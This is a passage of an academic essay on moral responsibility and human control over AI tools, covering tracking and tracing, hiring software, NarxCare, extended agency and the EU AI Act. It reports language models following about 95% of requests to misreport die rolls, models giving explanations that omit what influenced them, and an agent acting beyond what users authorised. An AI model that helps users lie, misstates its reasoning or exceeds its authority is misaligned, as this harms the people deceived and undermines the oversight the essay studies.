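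Ownership can also lapse. If the supplier changes how the program ranks people without telling Herbert, he arguably never took responsibility for the process behind next week's shortlist.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted these two conditions to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Campaigners had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about weapons that select their own targets. They argued that a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts her isn't really in control.

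Reasons-responsiveness became the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with temperature but not humidity. A hiring system that tracked the reasons for choosing an employee would rank an applicant differently if her skills were different, but not if her race were.

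The idea of ownership became the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for them. A company can't meet this condition by picking someone to blame. Kozlovski explains that, for the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, tracing would have required a responsible person with suitable training and a car designed so that that person could realistically act on their responsibility.

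In this theory, a "system" includes more than the machine. For a self-driving car, it also includes the people in the car, the other traffic and the law. Speed limits in the software or a passenger telling the car to slow down could each make the system respond to the reasons for driving safely.

The broad definition makes the theory flexible, but it also allows someone other than the tool's user to meet the conditions for control. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person who acts has to own the process. Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the system's design or use. If an engineer at the supplier understands the hiring program and accepts responsibility for it, the system could pass the test even if Herbert understands nothing about it. That may be enough to avoid a responsibility gap, but it wouldn't justify blaming Herbert.

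### Four design properties and a hiring system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, whose backgrounds range from engineering to philosophy and ethnography, wanted to turn tracking and tracing into something designers could work on. They brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions, grouped the ideas and arrived at four properties. The properties don't follow strictly from the theory, so other researchers might have chosen somewhat different ones.

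They apply the properties to an invented hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their words, tone of voice and facial expressions. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software automatically lists everyone who reaches it. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money on screening and hopes the software will discriminate less than people do.

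The system should first have an explicit moral operational design domain. Engineers of automated vehicles already specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add to this what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure people, but it ought to be used only to hit nails. The hiring software can score anyone with a camera, but whether it ought to depends on reasons that may conflict, such as the employer's wish to attract more applicants and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. An employer might conclude that the software shouldn't score people with facial paralysis, and have a person interview them instead.

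People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, the main difficulty is that they may represent competence differently. An employer may think of teamwork as helping colleagues, while the software may have learned to associate it with smiling, because smiling employees happened to get good reviews. Both scores would be labeled "teamwork" but would measure different things.

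The people involved must have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems, which we can write as:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they can't control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A manager with the final say on hiring has authority, but if she signs off the software's list without assessing anyone, she lacks the ability to use that authority well. She could regain some of that ability by, for example, reading a sample of applications before seeing their scores.

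Finally, what the software does should be explicitly linked to decisions by people who are aware of their responsibility. When the manager sets the pass mark at 70, she should know at the time that she is responsible for excluding the people who score 69. If a rejected applicant complains, an investigator should be able to find out who set the mark and who chose the performance reviews as training data. This requires a record of every relevant decision. The paper acknowledges that this goes beyond what the original tracing condition required.

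The hiring system as described does badly on these properties. The employer has never decided whom the software should score, or checked what it counts as teamwork. The manager can't assess a score without an explanation, and an applicant who suspects a mistake has no score to challenge.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not enough to guarantee it, and they leave open how much of each a given system needs. They also point out that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it to do wrong. A bigoted employer who understood the software perfectly could use it to exclude the people he wanted to exclude, though he would be easy to blame for doing so.

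### Whether the user needs the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues doubt that this approach can secure responsibility for fully autonomous systems. They want a person to make many of the decisions, and argue that she often needs an explanation of the system's advice before she can be responsible for her decisions.

Their argument relies on the epistemic condition, a widely discussed requirement that a person be in a position to know what she is doing, under the relevant description, to be responsible for it. Someone might flip a light switch and, because of a freak wiring fault, electrocute her neighbour. She knows she is turning on a light but can't know she is electrocuting anyone, so she isn't directly responsible for the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert can be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her.

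An explanation could change this. If the program reports that it gave weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood. He can then check how the program rated similar applicants from elsewhere. Even if he is still unsure whether it discriminated, he knows that it may have, and he can fairly be blamed if he does nothing.

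Explanations matter most when a person's judgment differs from the program's output. Suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her grades, languages and work abroad, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whether or not he follows the program. If he learns that the program predicts April will leave early, he can consider whether that matters, which it might not for a two-year post.

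They conclude that unexplained advice puts the user in a dilemma. The program's advice adds nothing when it agrees with Herbert, and it undermines his responsibility when it disagrees and his own reasons aren't conclusive.

The first half of the dilemma is overstated, because agreement from an independent source is evidence that a judgement is right. In the Swedish screening study, the AI was useful partly because it examined the scans separately from the radiologist. The second half is weaker if the program has a good record on the same task, since Herbert could then reasonably defer to it. Baum and colleagues reply that such a record is often hard to establish. This is true of hiring, because employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

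Santoni de Sio objects more broadly, in a 2024 passage quoted by Kozlovski, that explainability is useful but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing responsibility gaps. Training, the right to contest a decision and better oversight can also help. The experiments on explanations partly support him, since people who see an explanation often agree more readily with wrong advice. Baum and colleagues mean explanations that cite only information the system relied on, but language models often leave out what influenced their answers. An invented reason would give Herbert a false idea of what he was doing.

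Statistics can sometimes reveal discrimination without an explanation of how it happened. An auditor who has the data and compares the right groups can see that something is wrong with the program in the table, which passed very few Black women, without knowing why it did so. But Herbert couldn't tell from those statistics whether April herself should have been on the list. The company can answer for the overall pattern without reasons for individual decisions, but a manager who has to answer to April needs reasons in her case.

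### Whose reasons count

Suppose Herbert wants to hire his friends. A program that responded to this wish would follow his reasons very closely, but hardly in the sense meant by the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp therefore asks what kind of reasons a system should track.

A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If the forecast is wrong, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason. Earlier writers had mostly described tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. An addict acts on a motivating reason every time she takes a drug, but she cannot respond to the normative reasons for stopping, which is why theories like Fischer and Ravizza's excuse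 her. A theory of control that borrows from them should therefore be about normative reasons too.

This seems right for hiring, but it could make some tools very controlling. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has every reason not to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. People who want to make a tool their own usually want it to let them make some bad decisions, at least about their own lives.

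Defining tracking by good reasons also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Some defenders of tracking hoped it would identify the responsible person as the one whose reasons the system follows. But according to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason, to bring about as much happiness as possible. The car designer's reason to avoid a crash is then also the driver's, so it can't show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp says defenders can reject theories of this kind, go back to motivating reasons, or use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility. He prefers the last option, which makes it more important to settle who has to satisfy the tracing condition.

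Sometimes good reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. An employer may face a similar choice between two applicants, one more experienced and the other more inventive. A program that ranks one above the other hides that choice. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research. One sensible step would be for the program to mark such cases and leave them to Herbert, whose decision would then reflect something of what he values.

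A system also can't respond to reasons that never reach it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) discuss NarxCare, the opioid risk program that can count a pet's medicine against its owner. This happened to a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition. She had to leave hospital because of her high score and had no chance to explain herself. Travelling a long way to a doctor or pharmacy can also raise a patient's score, although people in the countryside often have no alternative. In one study they cite, such a measure flagged patients for visiting many doctors and pharmacies, and a fifth of those patients had cancer.

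They call this epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a person who knows things. The hospital treated the woman as a source of data and gave her no chance to tell it what only she knew. Better training data wouldn't solve this, because much of what matters about pain comes from the patient's own account. The system had no way to respond to her relevant reasons, so it failed the tracking condition.

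Doctors officially make the decision, but they have less authority than their job description suggests because overriding a high score carries legal risk. By the rule above, they should also bear less responsibility. Managers may also count the program as a success whenever prescriptions fall, even if some patients turn to illegal drugs.

Patients with an addiction sometimes mislead their doctors, so a system that accepted every patient's account would defeat its purpose. But this doesn't justify excluding patients' accounts, since a doctor can easily verify some of what they report, such as a vet's prescription. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that patients' accounts matter less in some other uses of AI, such as radiology.

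### Devices that create or undermine moral agency

So far, the user has been someone who can act responsibly if the tool allows it. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, consider devices that affect whether a person is capable of responsible action at all. They adapt a definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, by which someone is a moral agent if and only if she is:

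- capable of making free choices
- capable of deliberating about what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons
- motivated and able to act on that deliberation

People can have each of these capacities to a greater or lesser degree, and may have it in some situations but not in others.

One of their imaginary characters, Riku, can't read other people's emotions. He often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he can't think about what he ought to do next, though he would like to. He then gets a smart helmet that detects emotions from people's faces, movements and voices. Once he is used to it, he takes other people's feelings into account. The helmet makes him a moral agent in situations where he wasn't one before, and people can now blame him for ignoring their feelings.

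Another character, Jari, buys a device to improve his memory. At first he enjoys recalling his past in detail. But the device sometimes produces vivid memories of things that never happened, and over time he forms many false beliefs about the people around him. He bases moral decisions on these beliefs, so he can no longer deliberate properly. The device has undermined the moral agency he had before he bought it.

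Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe the two men differently, even though each has a device that does part of his thinking. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but we would rather say that Jari is a moral agent whose device is getting in his way.

They explain the asymmetry by separating two questions. The first is which parts make up a process of thinking, and the answer may well be the same in both cases. The second is which parts make up an agent. They answer it by starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever provides those capacities as part of the agent. Riku's helmet is part of the agent because it provides one of these capacities, while Jari's device is not because it damages one.

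If Riku's helmet begins to misclassify anger as amusement on Tuesday, then on this view it was part of the agent on Monday and is now an outside obstacle, although he wears it in the same way. That seems strange as an account of what Riku consists of, but it makes good sense as a guide to blame. We would excuse his tactlessness on Tuesday unless he should have noticed that something was wrong, so his responsibility would depend on whether he had any means of noticing.

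Telakivi and colleagues think that responsibility in cases like Jari's also depends partly on whether he chose the device knowing the risks. He should also be able to stop using it, but that may be hard. He could become dependent on it, or be left with false memories even after he takes it off.

A device may also seem to reduce the credit its user deserves. Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious, and stopping himself takes enormous effort. His behaviour improves with a smartwatch that warns him when an attack of anxiety is coming and suggests ways to calm down. We might admire his self-control less now that it takes less effort, but nobody expects his teammates to make a heroic effort just to behave decently. Telakivi and colleagues think the main benefit of such devices is that they let people like Ilari meet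 ordinary expectations without that burden.

All the characters are invented, and most of the devices don't yet exist in this form. The cases clarify what we would say about such people, but they can't show how often a real device would help or harm.

### Whether a device can be part of an agent

Some philosophers object that only the human part of such a pair can be an autonomous agent. They argue that being responsible for an action requires experiencing it as one's own and understanding what it means, and a helmet can do neither. Even David Chalmers, who helped to propose the extended mind, argued in 2019 that consciousness doesn't extend beyond the head in the same way, because the brain has to perceive what is in a notebook before it can use it. If Otto committed a crime that he could remember only by reading his notebook, we would blame Otto, not the notebook.

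Telakivi and colleagues can accept most of this. Like Heersmink, they don't think a device shares the blame. Following Hernandez-Orallo and Vold, they distinguish a person who acts through a device from a team of a person and a machine. A helmet isn't autonomous, so it can't be Riku's partner, and Riku bears the responsibility himself. They also agree with other philosophers that the most important questions, such as whether someone is manipulating the user, don't depend on whether the device counts as part of him.

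The objection therefore seems right about whom to blame, but it doesn't count against the claim that a device can make someone fit or unfit for blame. Glasses aren't part of a driver's conscious mind, but they affect whether we can fairly blame her for missing a red light.

### When strict control amounts to a ban

Wood (2026) worries that some definitions of meaningful human control are so strict that no autonomous system could satisfy them. His examples are mostly military. The campaign group Article 36 called for human control over "individual attacks". Wood calls such a requirement a "ban in disguise" because, taken literally, it would prohibit any weapon that selects targets without supervision, including anti-missile defences that armed forces already use, which have to react faster than people can.

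He thinks that the tracking condition also demands too much. Suppose he sets the thermostat in his office and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is cold. This moral reason is one the thermostat can't respond to, but he is surely in control of the thermostat, though he has used that control badly.

His alternative is for people to control a system in advance by limiting where, when and how it operates. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. She can't intervene once the weapon is on its way, but the result still depends on her decisions.

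Defenders of tracking have a good reply about the thermostat, which is that their theory counts the user as part of the system. A host who remembers his guest and turns up the heating therefore makes the whole system respond to her needs. If he forgets, both sides will blame him. The two sides disagree more deeply about weapons, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons were likely to fail the tracking condition.

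Setting limits in advance is practical outside the military too. Herbert could allow the program to put applicants forward but never to reject them, and use it only for jobs like those in its training data. The home-built insulin systems have a similar limit, since their dose changes soon expire. But how well such limits work depends on how well the user knows the system's weaknesses. The commander, for example, has to know about the farm machinery before she can plan around it.

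Wood also assumes that people act in good faith and that humans have ultimate control over the program, which he says rules out systems that learn while in use, the kind Matthias was writing about. So the argument shows how someone can answer for a machine she isn't watching, provided its behaviour stays within limits she understood when she started it, but it doesn't close Matthias's original gap.

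### Taking on responsibility voluntarily

When nobody is responsible for what a machine does, perhaps someone could agree to take responsibility. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior commander, as a condition of holding her rank, accept the blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. They compared this to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks.

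Agreeing to accept blame for a robot's actions doesn't change whether a commander deserves it, because blame normally implies fault. If she took every reasonable precaution and the robot still killed civilians, she did nothing wrong. If she was careless, she is to blame whether she agreed or not. Her agreement could also make her a convenient scapegoat, since the organisation could point to her signature.

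A more modest proposal is that people take on answerability instead of blame. Someone involved in building or using the system would commit to explaining what happened, apologising, finding out how the victims are and trying to prevent a repetition. Much like a promise, this creates a new obligation. She could make the commitment before or after the harm. It would be odd for a stranger to volunteer, because a stranger couldn't explain what happened and might distract attention from the people who could.

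This gives victims something they have good reason to want. April would have someone who owed her an explanation and whom she could press for it. But nobody has to volunteer, so the gap may stay open. An employer could make answerability part of the job, which seems fairer than making blame part of it, because an employee can explain and apologise without being guilty.

But Herbert can keep such a promise only if he can find out what happened. If the program keeps no record of why it ranked April last, and the supplier won't tell him, he can apologise to her but not explain the ranking. A company that asks its staff to answer for a tool therefore has to give them access to the tool's records and the power to have it corrected.

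## How design changes the responsibility people feel

Herbert may owe April an explanation without feeling that her rejection was his doing. Experiments can measure how a tool's design affects what he feels and what other people think of him, but they can't settle whether he was in fact responsible.

Psychologists who study responsibility measure three things that are easy to confuse. The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused something. Accepted responsibility is how far a person agrees that she was responsible for an outcome. Assigned blame is how much blame observers think she deserves. A driver whose car brakes by itself may not feel that she stopped it, but may still accept responsibility for relying on the brakes. If the car hits someone, bystanders may blame the manufacturer.

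### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers can ask people how strongly they feel they caused an event, but the answers may be biased. Many therefore also measure intentional binding, the tendency for the time between a voluntary act and its effect to seem shorter than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person presses a key, hears a tone 400 milliseconds later, and judges the gap to be 300 milliseconds. When she hears two tones 400 milliseconds apart without pressing anything, she judges the gap to be 350. The binding is the difference between her two estimates, 50 milliseconds.

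*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this method to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared in the way, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all of this. At the next level, the software chose the heading, and at the one after that it also set the wheel, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched.

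A message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command. Participants estimated this delay on each trial. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each increase in automation, participants perceived a longer delay and gave lower ratings of causation. They pressed the same button at three of the four levels, so leaving an operator the final button doesn't preserve her sense of having caused the result. But the effect on time estimates didn't appear at the shortest delay, and the study had only 13 participants. The lower ratings aren't necessarily distorted, since participants who only watched the software work were right to say they hadn't caused the manoeuvre.

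Later research has made the time estimates harder to interpret. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues had people press a button in virtual reality or watch a virtual hand press it. The delay before the effect seemed equally short in both cases, which suggests that binding reflects a perceived link between cause and effect, regardless of who acts.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. When they grouped delays of the same length together, people judged the delay to be 271 milliseconds on average after they pressed the button themselves and 335 milliseconds after the virtual hand pressed it. Two further experiments, closer to the original method, also failed to reproduce the 2019 finding.

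However, pressing a button involves moving and preparing to move, which can affect how people perceive time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, therefore had people press a key in both conditions of one experiment. In one condition, the key press made a symbol change colour. In the other, the symbol had been changing colour all along, so the last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but the binding was the same in both.

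Binding also varies widely between people. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* describes two datasets whose averages looked normal, but 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other showed a shift in the unexpected direction for either the act or its effect. A recent virtual-reality study, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, found no binding at all.

Berberian's ratings are therefore better evidence than the time estimates. Researchers also can't assume that an indirect measure of agency predicts how much responsibility people will accept. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets acted as drone operators. An indirect measure of their agency rose when the decision was morally difficult, while they reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI.

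### Choice and accepted responsibility

Some systems leave the operator only one possible action. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects the responsibility people accept. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each one, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six actions available or greyed out some of the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one.

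The AI always left the correct action available, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action accepted less responsibility than those with two, four or six. They also felt less knowledgeable and less like the cause of the crash. The groups with two or more actions did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as operators keep a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, which look like choices but can't prevent harm.

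Their own experiment is a good reason to take that warning seriously. No action could have prevented the final crash, yet people with six options accepted more responsibility for it than people with one. A company could get the same effect by giving its operators a menu of useless options, like Horizon's menu, which offered no way to dispute a shortfall.

The group with a single option decided faster and more accurately, as expected, since the only available button was the correct one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference to accuracy. The only restriction that clearly improved performance therefore also reduced the responsibility people accepted. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

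This is one study of novices with nothing real at stake, so its threshold of two options needs further testing. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews an earlier experiment in which people also felt least in control with a single option, but their sense of agency rose gradually as the number of options increased.

### Rules, examples and goals

A person can also distance herself from what a machine does by giving it vague instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people saw a die roll and reported the number. They earned one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

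The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. The table shows how many were honest.

| Method | What people did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number rolled | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
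| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered the program could report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The effect therefore replicated, though the same team ran both studies using the same game.

The 15% figure calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven, and some people may have chosen a middle setting without intending to lie. But the results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

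Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without stating it, which makes it easier for them to keep seeing themselves as honest. In one of the example sets that participants could choose, every report was a six whatever the die showed. People in a separate test generally understood what each set would lead the program to do. Even so, about half of the participants chose a dishonest set, which suggests they were less reluctant to cause a lie than to spell one out.

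It is less clear whether participants felt less responsible, because the researchers asked them afterwards about guilt and responsibility but found no pattern they could clearly interpret. The experiments show that an interface can change what people ask for, but the role of felt responsibility is still uncertain.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* gives some support to that guess. People dividing money with someone else could involve an AI in the decision, and those who did gave significantly less. They also tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI. Because people chose whether to involve the AI, they may have already decided to give less. However, people who generally cared more about others were more likely to use it, so the lower giving wasn't simply due to selfish people choosing the AI.

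### Safeguards, and clearer instructions

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, which can be precise or vague. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a chatbot that would report die rolls for them. About a quarter of the instructions requested cheating, similar to the share when people set explicit rules, and there was no evidence that people requested more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

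In a second task, about tax, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human to declare 85.0% of it and a chatbot to declare 82.9%, a statistically significant but small difference. Together, these results suggest that the form of the instructions matters more than whether a person or a machine receives them.

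Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although complying would have earned them more. Four language models followed about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax task. A colleague may refuse a dishonest request, and that safeguard can disappear when a person gives the job to software instead.

The researchers then added one of three messages to either the models' background instructions or the end of the user's request. A general message said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and a more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest said, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

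The strict ban at the end of the user's request worked best. In the die game, GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of the messages, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually kept cheating unless the request ended with that ban. This is hard for developers to apply, because they would have to write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one herself. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates don't show how current models behave, though the findings about people should stay valid for longer.

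Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. Suppose a landlord sets rental software to "maximise income", and it begins to invent repair charges. A better interface might ask him whether the software may charge for work that nobody has done. He would then have to explicitly approve or forbid the false charges. Showing him a sample bill instead might do less, given how many people picked the dishonest examples.

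Explicit instructions don't fully prevent cheating. About a quarter of people cheated when they had to write every rule, compared with 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves, a difference the researchers hadn't expected. The researchers also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, or making that the default. In both the die game and the tax task, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. But in the second die study, which gave people that option, those who chose to delegate were no more honest than people who had to delegate.

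Vague instructions can also hurt an honest user. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes "delegation regret" among students who used a general-purpose AI agent. They were unhappy that the agent had done things they hadn't meant to authorise, even when its output was correct. Their trust depended on the task, and they seemed most wary of actions that they couldn't undo and that other people would see. The paper recommends showing users the limits of what an agent may do.

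Nobody can write a rule for every step of a long job, and an agent that asks for approval at every step can overload the person overseeing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends adding some friction to make overseers think, but warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without checking them properly. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent draft a hundred emails freely but have it ask before sending them.

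### How observers assign blame

Observers' judgements matter partly because, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Researchers usually study these judgements by asking people to read a short invented story, or vignette, and rate the characters.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports studies in which 940 people read vignettes about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car with right of way approaches. In the main study, with 746 people, the driver has an AI assistant that is switched either on or off. The assistant gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashes or avoids the crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible,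 from −100 to 100.

When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible with the assistant on than with it off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, her rating was 43 points lower with the assistant on and the assistant's was 137 points higher, so the two shared the credit about equally. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants also described the assistant as a tool, although people don't normally hold tools responsible.

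The other 194 people read about a crash involving a warning system without AI. Switching it on didn't raise its rating, so observers seem to treat AI differently from other devices. It is less certain that they excuse the driver only when AI is involved, because her rating was also 17 points lower with the ordinary system on. That difference was compatible with chance in Longin and colleagues' main analysis, but their confidence interval for the raw difference excludes zero.

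Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a similar pattern when three hundred people read about a reviewer whose recommendation in a legal case turned out to be wrong. When AI had only searched for documents, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.6 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.0. When AI had written a recommendation that the reviewer could change, the averages were 4.4 and 3.2. When AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly looked for obvious procedural errors, they were 3.9 and 4.8.

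The finding that observers shift some responsibility from a person to an AI holds across different stories. But Liu and Li point out that their stories changed several things at once, including the reviewer's authority and her chances to step in. Observers may have excused her because she had less power rather than because AI was involved, and that would be reasonable.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes experiments on the tracking and tracing conditions. In the vignettes, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. The 780 participants judged the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

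An experiment with 260 people compared three kinds of oversight: a nurse had to approve each of a system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Judgements of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed little between the first two cases, although lawyers and regulators treat the distinction as important. Participants' judgements changed when the nurse had no control, especially their judgements of the nurse.

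The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings of the nurse and the AI hardly changed.

Observers thus seem to see bad design as a failing of the people higher up, but they don't excuse the operator because of it. Refusing to excuse the operator would be unfair to a nurse who couldn't have noticed that the system ignored relevant reasons, and it is how an operator ends up in a moral crumple zone. It also means a hospital can't count on the public to notice when it has given a nurse an impossible job.

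All these judgements are about fictional cases, and people might judge differently if they knew the nurse or had lost a relative.

### Whether feeling responsible makes people check

These experiments mostly measured other things, so they provide little evidence that a company can get operators to check a system more carefully by making them feel responsible. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance. Faas and colleagues measured speed and accuracy, not checking. Their participants could reject every available action, and the group that felt least responsible did so most often, in 22 of 700 decisions compared with 6 to 11 in the other groups. But rejecting everything couldn't save the drone, so these rejections are weak evidence of how carefully people checked.

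The most direct evidence is discouraging. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports research on what influences drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take control if something went wrong. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. The finding about control concerns intentions, and people might act differently on the road.

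Consequences can make people more careful. In the maze experiments, for example, larger rewards reduced overreliance. But people may respond to a larger reward because they have more to gain, without feeling any more responsible.

To test the idea properly, researchers would have to make some operators feel more responsible than others while giving all of them the same information, time and power to intervene. They could then plant errors in the system's output and count how many each group caught. They would also need to count the correct outputs each group rejected, because an operator afraid of blame could catch every error by rejecting everything.

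## Who is allowed to open and alter a tool

A farmer whose tractor stops with a fault code may know which part has failed and have a replacement. She may still be unable to finish the repair, even with a clearer display, because some electronic parts don't work until someone with the maker's software pairs them with the machine. Contracts, secrecy and copyright law can all stop people from opening or altering tools that they own and understand.

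A user may need four separate powers over a tool, and having one doesn't give her the others.

| Power | What the farmer could do with it | What might stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving information | Read the fault code and the data behind it | The maker keeps them secret |
| Testing | Check the tractor's yield estimates against a weighbridge | A licence forbids tests, or forbids publishing them |
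| Repairing or modifying | Pair the new part, or change the software | A digital lock, and a law against breaking it |
| Leaving | Take ten years of field records to another maker's system | The records exist only on the first maker's servers |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) has unusually detailed rules on what people in charge of an AI system must be able to see and do. Its main requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. The Act calls a system's supplier the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system in its work the "deployer". If Herbert, the manager whose program ranked April last, worked in Europe, his company would be the deployer.

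Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the supplier must provide instructions stating the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which might have warned Herbert about applicants like April. But suppliers of hiring software normally assess their own products, so his company would be relying on the seller's figures.

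The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Experiments have found that instructions don't remove this bias, so a warning in the manual would probably do little.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. Herbert's company would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and suspend the system if it had reason to think that using it as instructed was dangerous. It would have to keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. A logging rule like this would have done little to help Horizon's postmasters, because Fujitsu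 held the full record.

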